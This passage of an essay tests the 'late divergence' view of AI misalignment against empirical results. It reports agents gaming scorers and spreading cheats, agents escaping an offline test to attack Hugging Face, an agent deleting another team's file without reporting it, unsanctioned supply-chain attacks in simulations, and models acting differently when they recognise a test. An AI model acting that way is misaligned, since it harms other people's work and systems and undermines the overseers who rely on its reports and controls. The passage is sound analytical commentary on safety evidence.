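This is the kind of spread one would expect from cultural evolution, and it required no change to the models' parameters. Vaid registered the experiments before running them, which protects against choosing an analysis to suit the results. But nobody seems to have derived these results from the analogy beforehand, so this match, too, was made after the fact.

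Vaid's test with a new problem and an empty record is some evidence that the agents picked up a norm, and didn't just learn from a teammate's cheat that a shortcut existed. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again in this test, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The first group may have learned a general technique as well as the attitude that cheating is acceptable. A developer would have to deal with the cheating in either case, and a test of one agent working alone would have missed most of it.

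Something similar has happened outside an experiment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment with no internet access and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, where they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

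### How much developers' choices matter

Models from different companies misbehave at quite different rates, but their rates should be fairly similar if goal divergence is a fixed consequence of gradient descent. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One of its measures is how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. In one scenario, Faisal writes, an agent that was supposed to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

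| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Rates also vary widely among models from a single company. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The figures are imprecise (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the spread is too wide to be due to chance.

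The spread in rates fits the breeding and corporate analogies, in which the result depends on what somebody selects or rewards. It is harder to reconcile with a strong form of the evolution analogy, in which developers' efforts make little difference. But the rates can't show which choices matter, because the 20 models differ in at least 20 ways, including size, age, training data, and amount of reinforcement learning and safety training. One company may have trained its models on tasks that resemble these scenarios, although Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private. Another company's model may recognise more often that it is being tested.

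Experiments that change one thing and keep the rest fixed are better for this. For example, Anthropic changed one line in a prompt, and Redwood trained two models to cheat. Samyani and Jozdien ran the same kind of experiment with good traits. These experiments show that developers' choices can have large effects, and Gray Swan's figures suggest that the effects are also large in the models people use.

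A low rate on one test may not carry over to another. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated cybersecurity evaluations in which a model could attack computers it had no permission to touch. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests, came later, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem. A model might also rarely cheat on ordinary work yet still attack computers without permission in a simulation.

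*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about more serious settings. Anthropic's experiment supports this view, because cheating led to sabotage in it. It is less certain that a model that doesn't cheat on small tasks will behave well in serious settings, since it may be honest or may only expect somebody to check.

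### What today's models are too weak to show

All these results come from systems that people can still switch off, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the late divergence would appear only in much more powerful ones.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covers three kinds of risk, including misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section in October. It agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to their training or the safeguards around them. METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

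METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests where those limits lie. In 25 of the incidents, an agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR judges that some incidents came close in severity to what setting up a minimal "rogue deployment" would require, meaning one in which an agent runs outside its developers' control. But keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down seemed well beyond the agents' abilities.

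If a lack of ability is what keeps the risk low, then good outcomes so far don't show that the models' goals are good. Pessimists are right about this. Optimists can reply that a prediction which present evidence cannot count against also gains nothing from that evidence. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of cheating in some test whether or not late divergence is coming. Then neither a pass nor a failure should change anybody's mind about late divergence. If a pessimist thinks instead that the chance of cheating is 50% if late divergence is coming and 30% if it is not, a failure favours the pessimist by a ratio of

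0.5 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.7

and a pass favours the optimist by

0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4

A pessimist who counts the attack on Hugging Face as evidence must therefore also count GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, though one may be stronger evidence than the other.

Researchers can also test parts of the prediction separately, such as the claim that a mismatch can form in training and stay hidden until conditions change. In a small example from Højmark and colleagues, a late copy of o3 looked honest under one belief about the grader but broke its promise in 87% of attempts under the other. Anthropic's model, which behaved well in chat but sabotaged code as an agent, is a second example. Both support Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. But researchers found both mismatches in models far too weak to take over anything, which supports the critics who say developers can look for such problems early.

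Another part of the analogy is that new abilities bring out old aims, but there is less evidence for this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used skills that earlier systems lacked, apparently in pursuit of an ordinary aim, a high score. Researchers could test the idea by giving several generations of models the same opportunities to misbehave and checking whether the rate of misbehavior rises with ability. Changes in developers' safety training between generations would complicate the comparison, and so would missed cases. AISI notes that its counts of cheating are lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the agents' work may miss some.

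More capable models may also recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues put the false beliefs into documents partly because models often recognised a simpler version as a test, in which the prompt stated what the grader wanted. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. The researchers are not sure that their method will work on future models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

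The rest of the prediction is about what a system would do if it could escape correction altogether. Researchers can simulate that situation, but a model's behaviour in a simulation is informative only if the model treats it as real. They could not safely run the experiment for real, because if the pessimists were right, nobody could correct the system afterwards.
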